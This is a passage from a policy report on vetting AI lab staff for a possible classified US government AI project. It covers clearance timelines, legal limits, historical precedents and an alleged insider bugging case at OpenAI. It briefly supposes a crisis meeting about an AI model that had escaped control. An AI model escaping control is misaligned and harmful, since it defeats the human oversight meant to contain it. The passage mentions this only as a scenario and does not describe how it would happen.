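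Investigating people in advance would remove about half the wait, and the remaining half, adjudication, should be easier to shorten in an emergency. The 126 days of adjudication are probably mostly time in a queue. If so, the government could shorten them by assigning more adjudicators to urgent files or telling them to read those files first. More money and urgency would probably do less to speed up investigations, because investigators have to find former neighbors and colleagues who are willing to talk, and wait for other agencies and foreign governments to answer.

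A clearance also carries over well between agencies. Within the Department of War, DCSA takes a day or two to accept someone whom another office has already vetted. The Energy Department does not require a new background review for applicants with a current clearance from another agency, according to its *Defense Nuclear Security*. Planners would therefore not need to know in advance which department would run the project.

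### Interim clearances and emergency access

Most contractor employees could start work under an interim clearance instead of waiting eight months. The federal rule for contractors, which Jones summarizes, allows an interim clearance as long as nothing adverse has turned up. It lasts for up to a year, longer than the average Top Secret case takes, and the responsible agency can extend it.

Jones found no published figure for how long an interim clearance takes. The nearest measure is the time agencies need for a preliminary determination, which lets a new worker start a job before the full check is complete. From April to June 2026, these determinations took 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones. The council estimates that about 80 percent of people start work this way, although only about half of the agencies supplied data. These jobs may not involve classified information,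 so the 24-day figure is a rough guide to how fast the government can do early checks but does not predict the wait for researchers who need Top Secret material.

Interim clearances are least dependable for the core researchers on a secret project. An interim Top Secret clearance covers ordinary Top Secret information, but it gives access to nuclear weapons data or communications security material only if the holder already has a final Secret clearance, and then only up to the Secret level. Whoever runs a special access program decides whether to accept interim clearances. If officials put model weights in such a program, or if Congress passed a born-secret law for AI like the one for nuclear weapons data, the core researchers might have to wait for full clearances while colleagues on less sensitive work carried on. Their wait would be closer to LawAI's estimate of six months to over a year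 for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. The government can also withdraw an interim clearance, and the holder has no right of appeal.

In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible for it, including those without a clearance, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The disclosure must be as small as possible. An official could use this power to bring an uncleared researcher into a crisis meeting about a model that had escaped control, but it would be hard to justify using it for months of ordinary research by hundreds of people.

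### How long the last person would wait

When many people need clearances at once, some of the delay comes from the queue. Suppose that each case takes T weeks, that the agency starts k cases a week, and that n people need clearances. The last cases start after about n/k weeks and finish T weeks later, so the last person waits about

T + n/k weeks.

Suppose, for illustration, that each case takes 16 weeks (T), the agency starts 100 cases a week (k), and 2,000 people need vetting (n). The last person then finishes after 16 + 20 = 36 weeks. If the agency starts with the 200 essential people, they all finish within 16 + 2 = 18 weeks. This requires only a list of their names, and it halves the longest wait an essential person could face. The agency could also finish vetting all 2,000 people in 18 weeks by starting 1,000 cases a week.

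The 16-week figure for T depends on the government giving these cases priority. At the present contractor average for Top Secret, T is about 35 weeks, and the wait becomes 55 weeks with an unordered list and 37 with an ordered one. Ordering the list still saves 18 weeks, but that is a smaller share of the total wait because most of it is now spent processing each case.

Interim clearances change the result more. Suppose 80 percent of the essential 200 can get one four weeks after their cases start. Those 160 people are all at work by week 6, and the other 40 finish by week 18. Without interims, the 200 wait an average of 17 weeks, and the project loses 200 × 17 = 3,400 person-weeks. With interims, the 160 wait an average of 5 weeks and the other 40 still wait 17, so the project loses 160 × 5 + 40 × 17 = 1,480 person-weeks. Interim clearances therefore remove more than half of the loss that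 pre-clearing would otherwise have prevented, without vetting anyone before the trigger.

Nearly half of the remaining loss falls on the 40 people whose early checks were not clean. Pre-clearing would help them most, if they eventually pass. They would include people with foreign relatives or complicated finances, whose cases are often among the slowest. A planner who could investigate only a few people early might do better to choose essential staff by how complicated their backgrounds are than by seniority.

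### How earlier projects managed

Several times, the United States has had to vet large numbers of people for urgent work, and it has seldom stopped the work to do so.

The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which organized civilian science for the coming war from June 1940, gave contracts to universities and companies so that most scientists could stay where they were. It took over the government's small uranium program, and its chairman, Vannevar Bush, barred foreign-born scientists from the committee that ran the program, as F. G. Gosling recounts in the Energy Department's history *The Manhattan Project*. Fermi and Szilard were therefore kept off the uranium committee but could continue their research. In August 1940 Army intelligence reported that Fermi was a Fascist and Szilard pro-German, and advised against employing either man on secret work. Both claims were wrong, since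 both men had fled Fascist or Nazi rule. Within months both were working at Columbia University under an NDRC contract. The vetting was done early enough, but officials made progress by disregarding its conclusions.

The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. The Army reserved its closest investigations for those with access to important secrets, and it relied heavily on compartmentalization, telling each worker only what the job required. In the project's most famous security case, a full investigation conflicted with the schedule. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, chose J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the new bomb laboratory, although Oppenheimer had many Communist friends and relatives. The laboratory opened at Los Alamos in the spring of 1943, before Oppenheimer had a final clearance. In June an Army counterintelligence officer recommended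 removing him. On 20 July Groves ordered his staff to issue the clearance without delay, whatever their file contained, because Oppenheimer was essential. The order appears in the transcript of the 1954 hearing that ended with Oppenheimer losing his clearance.

Oppenheimer worked for months before he was cleared, so an earlier investigation would not have let him start sooner. It would have given security officers an earlier chance to keep him out, which might have delayed the bomb. Pre-clearing AI staff would create the same risk, because adjudicators who decide cases before a crisis have little reason to make exceptions for someone whose importance is not yet obvious.

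The serious harm at Los Alamos came from people the system had approved. Theodore Hall, an American recruited at 18, passed secrets to the Soviet Union and was too young to have much of a past to investigate. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, arrived with the British mission, and Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists had been checked. Relying on Britain's vetting saved time, but it also carried Britain's mistake into the American project. If every agency accepted staff from a pre-cleared pool within days, a vetting error could spread in the same way.

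The closest parallel to a takeover of the AI labs came on 1 January 1947, when the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission inherited about 4,000 government employees and 38,000 contractor employees, many of whom already knew important secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required an FBI investigation of everyone with access to restricted data. Applying this requirement from the first day would have closed the laboratories, so Congress included a transition clause that let people the Army had already given access keep it until their new investigations were finished. This almost eliminated the delay for existing staff, but new recruits still had to wait.

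The Act also let Oppenheimer advise the commission from the start of 1947 with full access to its secrets. The FBI sent the commissioners his file in March, and they confirmed his clearance in August. The long review left others insecure, and until 1948 the commission had no formal procedure for people whose clearances it questioned. The government gained time by keeping existing staff on while it checked them, but it risked employing spies or people who were otherwise unfit.

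Congress could reasonably model the grace period in an AI law on the 1946 clause. A researcher who helped invent a training method will still know it after Congress makes it secret, so barring her from the office would stop her work without taking away that knowledge. It would keep her from learning new secrets, though, so a cautious government might let existing staff continue their current projects but admit only cleared people to the next model. That would give DCSA perhaps several months to catch up. The 1947 precedent is weaker in one respect, since the Army had already investigated many of the people the commission inherited, whereas most AI staff have had no government check.

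The federal takeover of airport screening shows the risk of putting a hiring deadline ahead of vetting. After the September 11 attacks, Congress gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) one year, until November 2002, to replace private screeners with federal ones. The agency hired around 55,000 people and met the deadline, but it let many of them start before their background checks were complete. By mid-2003 it had dismissed more than 1,200 of them because of what the checks found, including dozens with felony convictions. In January 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that some screeners had kept working after the agency received damaging information about them.

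About 2 percent of the screeners lost their jobs in this way. The figure does not apply to AI researchers, who come from a different labor market and whose problems would more often concern foreign ties than theft. But the workaround can outlast the emergency, as it did at TSA, which had more than twenty years to fix its checks. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, November 2026) reports that auditors found lax enforcement at about 20 airports, where some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices.

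If a future government behaved as its predecessors did, pre-clearing would save little working time. Its main benefit would be that fewer unvetted people had access to secrets during a project's first months. This is a security benefit, especially valuable if foreign intelligence services are waiting for such a moment, and it should be compared with those of other security measures. Pre-clearing would save more time if officials today enforced the rules more strictly than Groves did. They might well, because the modern system is more formal and whoever waived the checks could easily be blamed for a leak of model weights.

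### What else would hold up a classified project

Cleared staff also need somewhere to work, which first requires a facility clearance for the company. The National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* lays out the steps. An agency or an existing contractor must sponsor the company for a specific contract. The company then has 20 days to submit a package on its ownership, managers and governance. DCSA checks the package for completeness until about day 45. The company can correct a faulty package once. After a second failure, DCSA closes the case and the company has to find sponsorship again.

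The managers who must be cleared first usually include the senior manager responsible for the company, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats. Once they have interim clearances, the company can receive an interim facility clearance, as long as there is no unresolved foreign influence over it. Clearing these three or so people at each lab could therefore save more time than clearing its next hundred researchers.

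Foreign investment can take longer to resolve. DCSA checks every layer of ownership for anyone with 5 percent or more, and a risky holding may require a special agreement or a proxy board of American citizens. Anthropic's investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and other labs have raised money in the Gulf. DCSA aims to finish its review within 14 days of receiving a package in 90 percent of cases, and to have any required protections in place within another 45 days on average. If it met these targets, a lab that used its full 20 days to prepare the package would wait about 11 weeks in total. A rule the Pentagon proposed in May 2026 would make the targets harder to meet, because it would extend ownership reviews to many unclassified contracts and multiply the agency's caseload.

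The company then needs rooms and computers approved for classified work. Building a secure room for compartmented intelligence and getting it approved generally takes months and can take more than a year. Sharing may help with ordinary office work. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026) describes a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own. Systems on that scale could not train a frontier model, which requires tens of thousands of chips running together for months. The technicians who replace failed parts in a classified data center would also need clearances, though they seldom appear on lists of essential AI staff.

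Amazon and Microsoft already run cloud services for Top Secret data, and in November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers, starting construction in 2026. Until capacity on that scale opens, officials would have to secure an existing commercial data center or wait years for a new one.

Suppose that the staff are ready P weeks after the government announces its plan, the site is ready after S weeks, and the secrecy rules take effect after W weeks. Ordinary work can go on until week W, and classified work can begin once both the staff and the site are ready. Pre-clearing then saves

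max(P, S, W) − max(S, W) weeks,

which is zero whenever the site or the legal deadline comes later than the clearances. The following table uses the earlier example of 200 essential people and assumes that the rules take effect immediately, so W = 0.

| An approved site is ready | Weeks saved without interim clearances (P = 18) | Weeks saved for those who get interims (P = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Already | 18 | 6 |
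| After 11 weeks | 7 | 0 |
| After a year | 0 | 0 |

Pre-clearing staff saves the most time when the government insists on clearances and an approved site already exists. This would be the case if a national laboratory borrowed a few dozen researchers from a company to examine a dangerous model, though such a project needs far fewer than 2,000 people. If a president instead let the labs keep working in their ordinary offices until secure ones were ready, the site would cause no delay. But an administration that allowed secret work in an unapproved building would probably also let uncleared people do it, at least for a while, so missing clearances would cause no delay either.

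## Whether clearances can be granted before there is a need

The government cannot lawfully grant clearances to most lab staff under current rules. An agency can clear people for work it has or has planned, but it cannot build up a pool of cleared people for work that may never exist. The exceptions might cover a few hundred people at the leading companies, and a president could widen them with a new order.

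### What the rules require

President Clinton set the basic rule in August 1995 with Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information across the executive branch. Under section 2.1 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), officials may request or grant eligibility only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". It adds, "Requesting or approving eligibility in excess of actual requirements is prohibited." Each agency must also keep the number of people it clears to the minimum its functions require. President George W. Bush amended the order in 2008, adding continuous evaluation of people who hold clearances, but he did not change the need requirement.

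The order distinguishes a "need for access" from a "need-to-know". A need for access is a finding that someone requires a certain level of classified information, such as Top Secret, to carry out or assist an authorized government function. A need-to-know concerns specific information. Of the two, an agency has to find only a need for access to grant eligibility, so an official who wants to clear a researcher early has to name the function she would serve but doesn't have to know which secrets she would see. He also has to name a function for an interim clearance, which section 3.3 allows when official work cannot wait for the investigation to finish.

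Companies face a stricter version of the limit. As of July 2026, the industrial security rule for contractors that do classified work (32 CFR part 117) allowed a company to request a clearance only if access was essential to tasks under a classified contract. The company had to keep its requests to the minimum number of people and could not use them "to establish a cache of cleared employees". It could request a clearance for a recruit who had not yet started work only if the recruit had accepted a written offer and would start within 45 days of getting the clearance.

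### How far ahead "foreseeable" reaches

Clinton's order does not define "foreseeable". A lawyer who wanted to clear lab staff early would point out that Clinton could have written "existing" if he had meant only current work. Clearances take months, so almost every need is still in the future when the request is made. In ordinary legal use, an event can be foreseeable even if it probably won't happen. LawAI similarly reasons that it is prudent to clear crisis responders beforehand because they would plausibly need classified information in an AI emergency, even though nobody can predict its exact form. The lawyer could make the same argument about a state AI project, which a commission advising Congress has already recommended.

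The surrounding words support a narrower reading. The need must be "demonstrated" as well as foreseeable, and a forecast about the industry does not demonstrate a particular engineer's need. Approvals may not exceed "actual requirements". The need must also come from a "lawful and authorized governmental function", and running a national AI project is not yet an authorized function of any agency. The 45-day limit on recruits also fits this reading, because it ties the clearance to a job with a start date.

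The narrow reading is better. An agency can foresee needs that follow from its own plans, such as a signed contract or a scheduled evaluation. If mere possibilities counted, the ban on excess requests would exclude almost nobody. If a president ordered a secret project to open in six months, officials could start clearing people as soon as the order was given, but the process takes eight months for the average contractor employee.

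It is less clear whether a written contingency plan creates a need for clearances. If the Energy Department had an approved plan to take charge of a dangerous model in an emergency, and the plan listed forty posts by function, its lawyers could argue that filling those posts in advance was an actual requirement. They would have a much weaker case for clearing the rest of the lab's researchers.

Section 7.2 of the order requires the attorney general to interpret the order when an agency head asks, so the government could settle whether early clearances are allowed before vetting begins. Courts are unlikely to settle it, because a person cleared too early has little reason to sue. But an official who knowingly grants eligibility in violation of the order risks suspension or removal, which gives security offices a reason to be cautious.

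### Three people under the two readings

A researcher who will help run a classified government evaluation of her company's model has a need on either reading, but she may have trouble finding a sponsor. If the company has no classified contract, it cannot request a clearance for her under the industrial rule. The agency could make her its own consultant, because the rule does not cover consultants to agencies and Clinton's order counts them as employees. For a one-time project, the agency would have to set a date or event on which her eligibility expires.

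An engineer at a company with no classified work has no demonstrated need for access, and the order also doesn't allow an agency to clear him. The order covers government employees, contractors, consultants and others who act "for or on behalf of an agency", along with people who have a conditional job offer that requires access. Working at a famous lab doesn't qualify him, because under section 3.1 nobody is eligible merely because of a title, position or affiliation. Even if the attorney general adopted the broad reading, an agency would have to give him a role before it could clear him.

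The expert who signs up for a crisis reserve is the most difficult case. In section 5(b) of NSPM-11, the White House told officials to start setting up a reserve of outside AI talent to help "as needed". The memorandum did not waive the need requirement, and agencies must carry out NSPM-11 consistently with existing law. An agency could give the expert the necessary status through what LawAI calls a "zero-hour" arrangement, hiring and clearing her in advance while she keeps her ordinary job until a crisis comes.

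Whether she has a need depends on what the agency asks her to do. If it only puts her name on a list, she doesn't qualify under the narrow reading. If it assigns her a crisis post and runs classified exercises every year, she has work that requires access. LawAI recommends regular exercises to keep reservists ready. These would also strengthen the legal case, provided they used classified material for a good reason. The armed forces already clear reservists for the posts they would fill when mobilized.

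| Person | Eligible if only planned work counts? | Eligible if a possible future event counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher on a classified evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer at a company with no classified work | No | Not without a role for an agency |
| Reservist whose name is on a list | No | Probably |
| Reservist with a crisis post and classified exercises | Probably | Yes |

Agencies that require a clearance of every employee, as the NSA does, are exempt from the demonstrated-need test. If the NSA hired 500 lab researchers as occasional employees, it could argue that none of them had to show an individual need. This argument is shaky because the ban on approvals beyond actual requirements is in a separate sentence from the exemption, and the duty to keep numbers to a minimum has no such exemption.

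An agency might also be able to investigate people without clearing them. According to the eCFR, the government uses the same tier of investigation for high-risk positions and Top Secret access. If a lab's engineers took on unclassified government work that an agency rated as high risk, the agency could presumably investigate them to that standard even if they didn't need classified access. Their files would then be ready for an adjudicator, which would save about 117 days, based on average times for contractors. This would work only for people who actually did the high-risk work.

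### Who has a need already

Some lab employees probably need clearances now because on 2 June 2026 Trump ordered classified testing of AI models. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company doesn't need cleared staff to receive an unclassified summary, but it does need someone who can read the details if it wants to dispute a result.

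Under the voluntary framework in the same section, a company can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Contractors wait an average of 243 days for a final Top Secret clearance, so an employee who applied at the start of that period would typically be cleared about seven months after it ended. The company therefore needs people who are cleared, at least provisionally, before a model is ready. Even on the narrow reading, its next planned test is a foreseeable need.

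At least five companies could be in this position. Edwards (2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluate their models before release. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments and build on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

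The government has not published the number of company staff involved. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials had met their deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says the White House consulted OpenAI and Anthropic, and defends some of the secrecy because a government would want to keep offensive cyber capabilities private anyway.

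Few company staff are likely to need clearances for testing. Government evaluators can do most of it, and Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* reports that David Sacks has said the framework applies only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". If each of the five companies needs 10 to 30 people to set up models in classified facilities and discuss the results, the total is 50 to 150. Classified contracts would add more, because engineers who maintain models on classified networks need clearances. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

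Under the rules in the eCFR, a company with a facility clearance must also keep its few key managers cleared and have enough other cleared employees to run its security program. Even if 300 people were cleared in all, most would be security testers, deployment engineers and managers. Few would be the researchers who design training runs, who would be the hardest for a state project to replace.

### What happens to an unused clearance

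When a contractor's employee no longer needs classified information, the company ends her access, but she may remain eligible. She can regain access without another investigation if she has stayed with the company, her last investigation is still current and no damaging information has emerged. LawAI, relying on official training material, puts the limit at 24 months without access, after which she needs a new clearance. The text of the 1995 order is more generous, letting officials reapprove someone within five years of her last investigation if she still works for the same employer and certifies that nothing relevant has changed.

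These allowances are for people who once needed access. If the 24-month limit also applied to someone who had never needed it, a clearance granted in January 2027 would lapse in January 2029. That would cover the government project Aschenbrenner forecasts by 2027 or 2028, but not one that started a year after that.

A clearance holder must report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, her company must report any adverse information about her, and automated record checks continue. Before a reinvestigation, the company has to confirm that she still requires eligibility, which it could not honestly do for someone it had sponsored only as a precaution. AI researchers also change jobs often, and one who moves to a startup with no classified contracts loses her sponsor.

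Under section 2.4 of the order, another agency must accept her clearance unless it has substantial information that she may not meet the standards. In exceptional circumstances, an agency head can also add checks for a special access program, as long as they don't duplicate the earlier ones. In practice, experts told LawAI, people who move between agencies can wait weeks or months for the new one to accept an active clearance, and contractors may have more trouble than government employees. Moves between departments can therefore take much longer than the day or two that DCSA takes within the Department of War.

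### Why the limit exists

The need requirement exists partly to limit how many people can access secrets. That is a weak reason to reject a small pool of cleared staff, since they would see nothing classified until a project began. Roughly four million Americans already hold clearances, so 2,000 more would increase the total by about 0.05 percent. However, foreign intelligence services would want a list of cleared AI researchers.

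Cost is a better reason to require a need before granting clearances. The government pays for contractors' clearances as well as its own employees', so companies would have little incentive to limit their requests if they could ask for as many as they liked.

Favoritism may be the most serious concern with AI companies. A contractor with a cache of cleared staff could start secret work sooner than a rival without one and would have an advantage in bidding. If officials could clear people before a specific job required it, they could give that advantage to the labs they liked. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in the Federal News Network report that the administration should not use the June order to punish companies for political reasons. Selective clearing would tempt officials to do the same, and it would be harder to detect because clearance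 decisions are largely confidential.

### What would have to change

The quickest change would be a new executive order. In 1994 Congress told the president to set procedures for access to classified information "by Executive order or regulation", according to the U.S. Code (1996), so he could rewrite section 2.1 without a new law. He could let agencies clear people named in an approved contingency plan and add those people to the order's definition of an employee. A cap on numbers and an expiry date would preserve much of the purpose of the current limit. The Pentagon would also have to amend the industrial rule before companies could submit the requests. A later president could revoke the arrangement.

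A statute would take longer than an executive order but would be harder to undo. Congress could also pay for the investigations, set neutral criteria for choosing companies, and bar employers from dismissing people who decline or fail vetting. An executive order could do little of this by itself.

A pilot could begin with a smaller legal change. Under the industrial rule, a contractor may ask for a waiver if it explains why compliance is impractical, proposes other safeguards and says how long the waiver should last. The agency that supervises the contractor could use this procedure to relax the ban on caches of cleared employees. It could not waive the president's order, so the pilot could still include only people with a demonstrated need for access to classified information.

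A Department of Homeland Security program would be a better model. Its purpose is to share classified information with critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and power plants, whether or not they sell classified services. Under rules in the eCFR, each company names a security contact who keeps track of its cleared employees. The program would suit Nevo's proposal to clear key people in industry so that officials can warn them about threats. A few people at each lab could qualify on that basis under the present order, but not researchers who would never receive the warnings.

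## Which staff to vet, and what to do about those who cannot be cleared

Current rules leave room for perhaps a few hundred clearances at the leading labs, and even a president who relaxed the rules would have to choose whom to vet first. Officials would do better to start with the work a state project could not do without than with the best-known researchers. They could then find out who does that work and vet those people in proportion to the damage they could do.

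### Choosing by function

A company could make the selection in four steps.

1. List the functions without which the project would stop. For a project that trains frontier models, these would include planning and running large training runs, preparing the data, keeping tens of thousands of chips working together, shaping a model's behavior after training, testing it for dangerous abilities, and protecting its weights.
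2. Name everyone who performs each function, and anyone else who could take over within a few weeks.
3. Grade each person by the harm they could do with the access the job gives them.
4. Set the depth of the checks by that grade.

Planners should decide whom to vet first by how hard they are to replace, and how deeply to vet them by how much harm they could do. A researcher who knows how to rescue a failing training run may be nearly irreplaceable, even though she may never need a copy of the weights. She belongs near the top of a list for pre-clearing because the project would stall without her. An administrator who can copy the weights may be easy to replace, but he needs a thorough check now because a spy in that job could do enormous damage whether or not the government ever takes over.

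Only the company can do step 2 properly. Job titles are a poor guide, and managers asked to name essential staff may well name their whole team. Records of who approves code changes, and whom colleagues call when a training run fails at night, would be more reliable. The company should also add a few people who do no research. Under the contractor rules in the eCFR, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must be US citizens, so a lab with a foreign head of security would have to give that post to someone else before doing classified work.

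### How closely to check each group

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose a workable scale for step 4, under which labs would match checks to access roughly as follows.

| What the person can reach | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary internal systems | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of a model's cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities | A review of substantive foreign contacts |
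| Raw model weights, or the means to disable a model's safeguards | A full review with a detailed questionnaire, covering foreign influence and finances, followed by continuous checks |

The middle level of vetting comes from US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar anyone. Reviewers look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties there, and other signs that a person might pass technology on. For the most sensitive jobs, labs would adapt the guidelines that government adjudicators use.

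Khawam and Schnabel designed this scale to help companies comply with export law, and passing its highest level would not make anybody eligible for access to classified information. The scale would still give a company a fair idea of who would pass a government investigation. The company would have to ask its own questions, because when an employee fills in Standard Form 86, the contractor's security staff may check the form only for completeness and may not use the answers for anything else.

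State law limits how a company can vet its staff on its own. In California, where most of the labs are based, an employer that buys an investigative report on an employee must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking staff for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the employee it covers. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation on access. That would solve the disclosure problem, but an employee could then lose her job on grounds that neither she nor her employer can examine.

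The scale also works only if a company knows what each employee can access. The Indian Express reports that five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. If the five are right, a lab that set vetting levels by job description would vet many of its engineers too lightly.

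### What vetting might have caught at OpenAI

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer arrested in October 2026 and accused of bugging OpenAI, is a useful test of the scale, though the allegations are still unproven. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), company staff found the recorder on 30 September in a room where Alfozan was not authorized to attend meetings.

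Prosecutors have not charged him with foreign espionage. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out that the 27 October indictment accuses him of intercepting oral communications and does not mention trade-secret theft or economic espionage. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied or acted for a foreign government, but they later told the court they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that on 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

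He would almost certainly have passed a check of immigration status and government lists when OpenAI hired him in July 2025. He had been a permanent resident since September 2020. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that a LinkedIn profile, which Reuters could not verify, listed study at MIT and Berkeley and earlier jobs at Meta and Microsoft.

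There was more to find in the engineer's foreign contacts. Prosecutors allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he had at least two Saudi bank accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch*. Some of his connections were public. The Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and in September 2026 he hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

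Even a reviewer who found all this might have let him through. The arms-export rule behind the middle level covers contacts with restricted countries, such as China and Iran, but Saudi Arabia is not one of them. It is also a business partner of American AI companies. Its state-backed AI firm, Humain, invested $3 billion in xAI, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, and court papers describe Saudi officials visiting OpenAI's offices on 9 September. A government adjudicator would probably have been stricter, because the rules for clearances count any doubt against the applicant. But Alfozan might never have had a review that strict. Nothing public shows that his job fell in the highest group, and OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

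Screening at hiring might also have missed the former OpenAI engineer because of timing. Prosecutors say the dozens of OpenAI recordings they have found date from September 2026, fourteen months after he joined, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Other technology company employees also began their misconduct after they were hired. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies based in China, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors said Saudi Arabia recruited Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter with a luxury watch and $300,000. Bloomberg News' *Twitter Spy Trial Exposes Betrayal of Saudi Arabia Dissidents* (2022) notes that he was a US citizen, so he would have passed a citizenship test. The U.S. Department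 of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* records his conviction.

OpenAI found the recorder in a routine check of the room, and security cameras linked it to Alfozan. According to the FBI complaint, he had spent about a month, until 16 September, asking an AI agent about meeting-room calendars. Khawam and Schnabel want labs to log what employees ask internal models, and a lab that reviewed such logs promptly could have questioned him two weeks before anyone found the device. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see a need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That seems right on the published allegations, because although deeper vetting might have flagged Alfozan, locked rooms, sweeps and logs were more likely to stop him.

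### Who cannot hold a clearance

Non-citizens are probably the largest group who cannot be cleared, and clearance rules, unlike export controls, include permanent residents in that group. President Clinton's 1995 order (Federal Register) lets an agency give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only what the United States could release to their country. Under the narrower rules for contractors, a company must urgently need the person's rare skills for a particular contract and have no cleared or clearable citizen readily available. The access granted to contractor staff, called a Limited Access Authorization, doesn't cover Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data, communications security or intelligence. Non-citizens also cannot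 start on an interim clearance.

Model weights would probably be Top Secret, so even a successful applicant could not work with them. A Canadian who has spent her career in Toronto and San Francisco might get access to some of the Secret engineering. A researcher who left Beijing four years ago almost certainly would not, because investigators would have to verify six years of her life in China, and the United States releases very little classified information to the Chinese government. (Alfozan's lawyers say he has lived in the United States for 15 years, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, so he would have met the ten-year test.)

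Citizens with close foreign ties can hold clearances, but they are more likely to be refused or to wait a long time. The order forbids discrimination by national origin but requires freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". A naturalized researcher whose parents live in Shanghai could be coerced through them even if she is entirely loyal. Adjudicators weigh the country, the closeness of the relationship and the strength of her ties to the United States. There is no fixed rule, so neither she nor her employer can be sure of the result in advance.

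Drug use is easier to deal with if people know the rules early. Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, and marijuana that is legal in California can still be unlawful under federal law. For past use, adjudicators consider how recent and frequent it was and whether the person has stopped. In 2021 the director of national intelligence told agencies that past marijuana use should not decide a case by itself. Lying about drug use on the form is a crime, and often hurts an application more than the drug use would have.

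No good figures exist for drug use at the labs, but even without them a company can tell essential staff today that any further use might keep them from getting a clearance later. Adjudicators consider how long ago a person stopped, so this free warning may help more people pass than an early investigation would.

### How many researchers this would exclude

Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure includes immigrants who became citizens decades ago and Americans who earned a degree abroad, so the share of non-citizens must be lower, perhaps much lower. It is therefore a mistake to treat 70 percent as the share who could not be cleared, as people often do.

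The figure may also describe company staff poorly. It may come from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, a study of top American AI researchers as of September 2022. The study found that about 74 percent had held university posts while publishing over the previous decade. Most were late in their careers or retired.

Newer evidence confirms that the labs depend on immigrants but does not show how many have naturalized. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, report that the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Labs, a small, hand-picked group, were all immrigrants, seven of them born in China. Lawfare reports that roughly 70 percent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad and that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical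 for AI Dominance* estimates that holders of the main skilled-worker visa make up 4.3 percent of the national AI workforce, but this covers only one visa and a far broader set of jobs than frontier research.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most top Chinese-origin researchers already in the United States have stayed, while limited data suggest that more of those in China are choosing not to come. If both trends continue, the non-citizen share of staff could fall as existing staff naturalize and fewer newcomers replace them.

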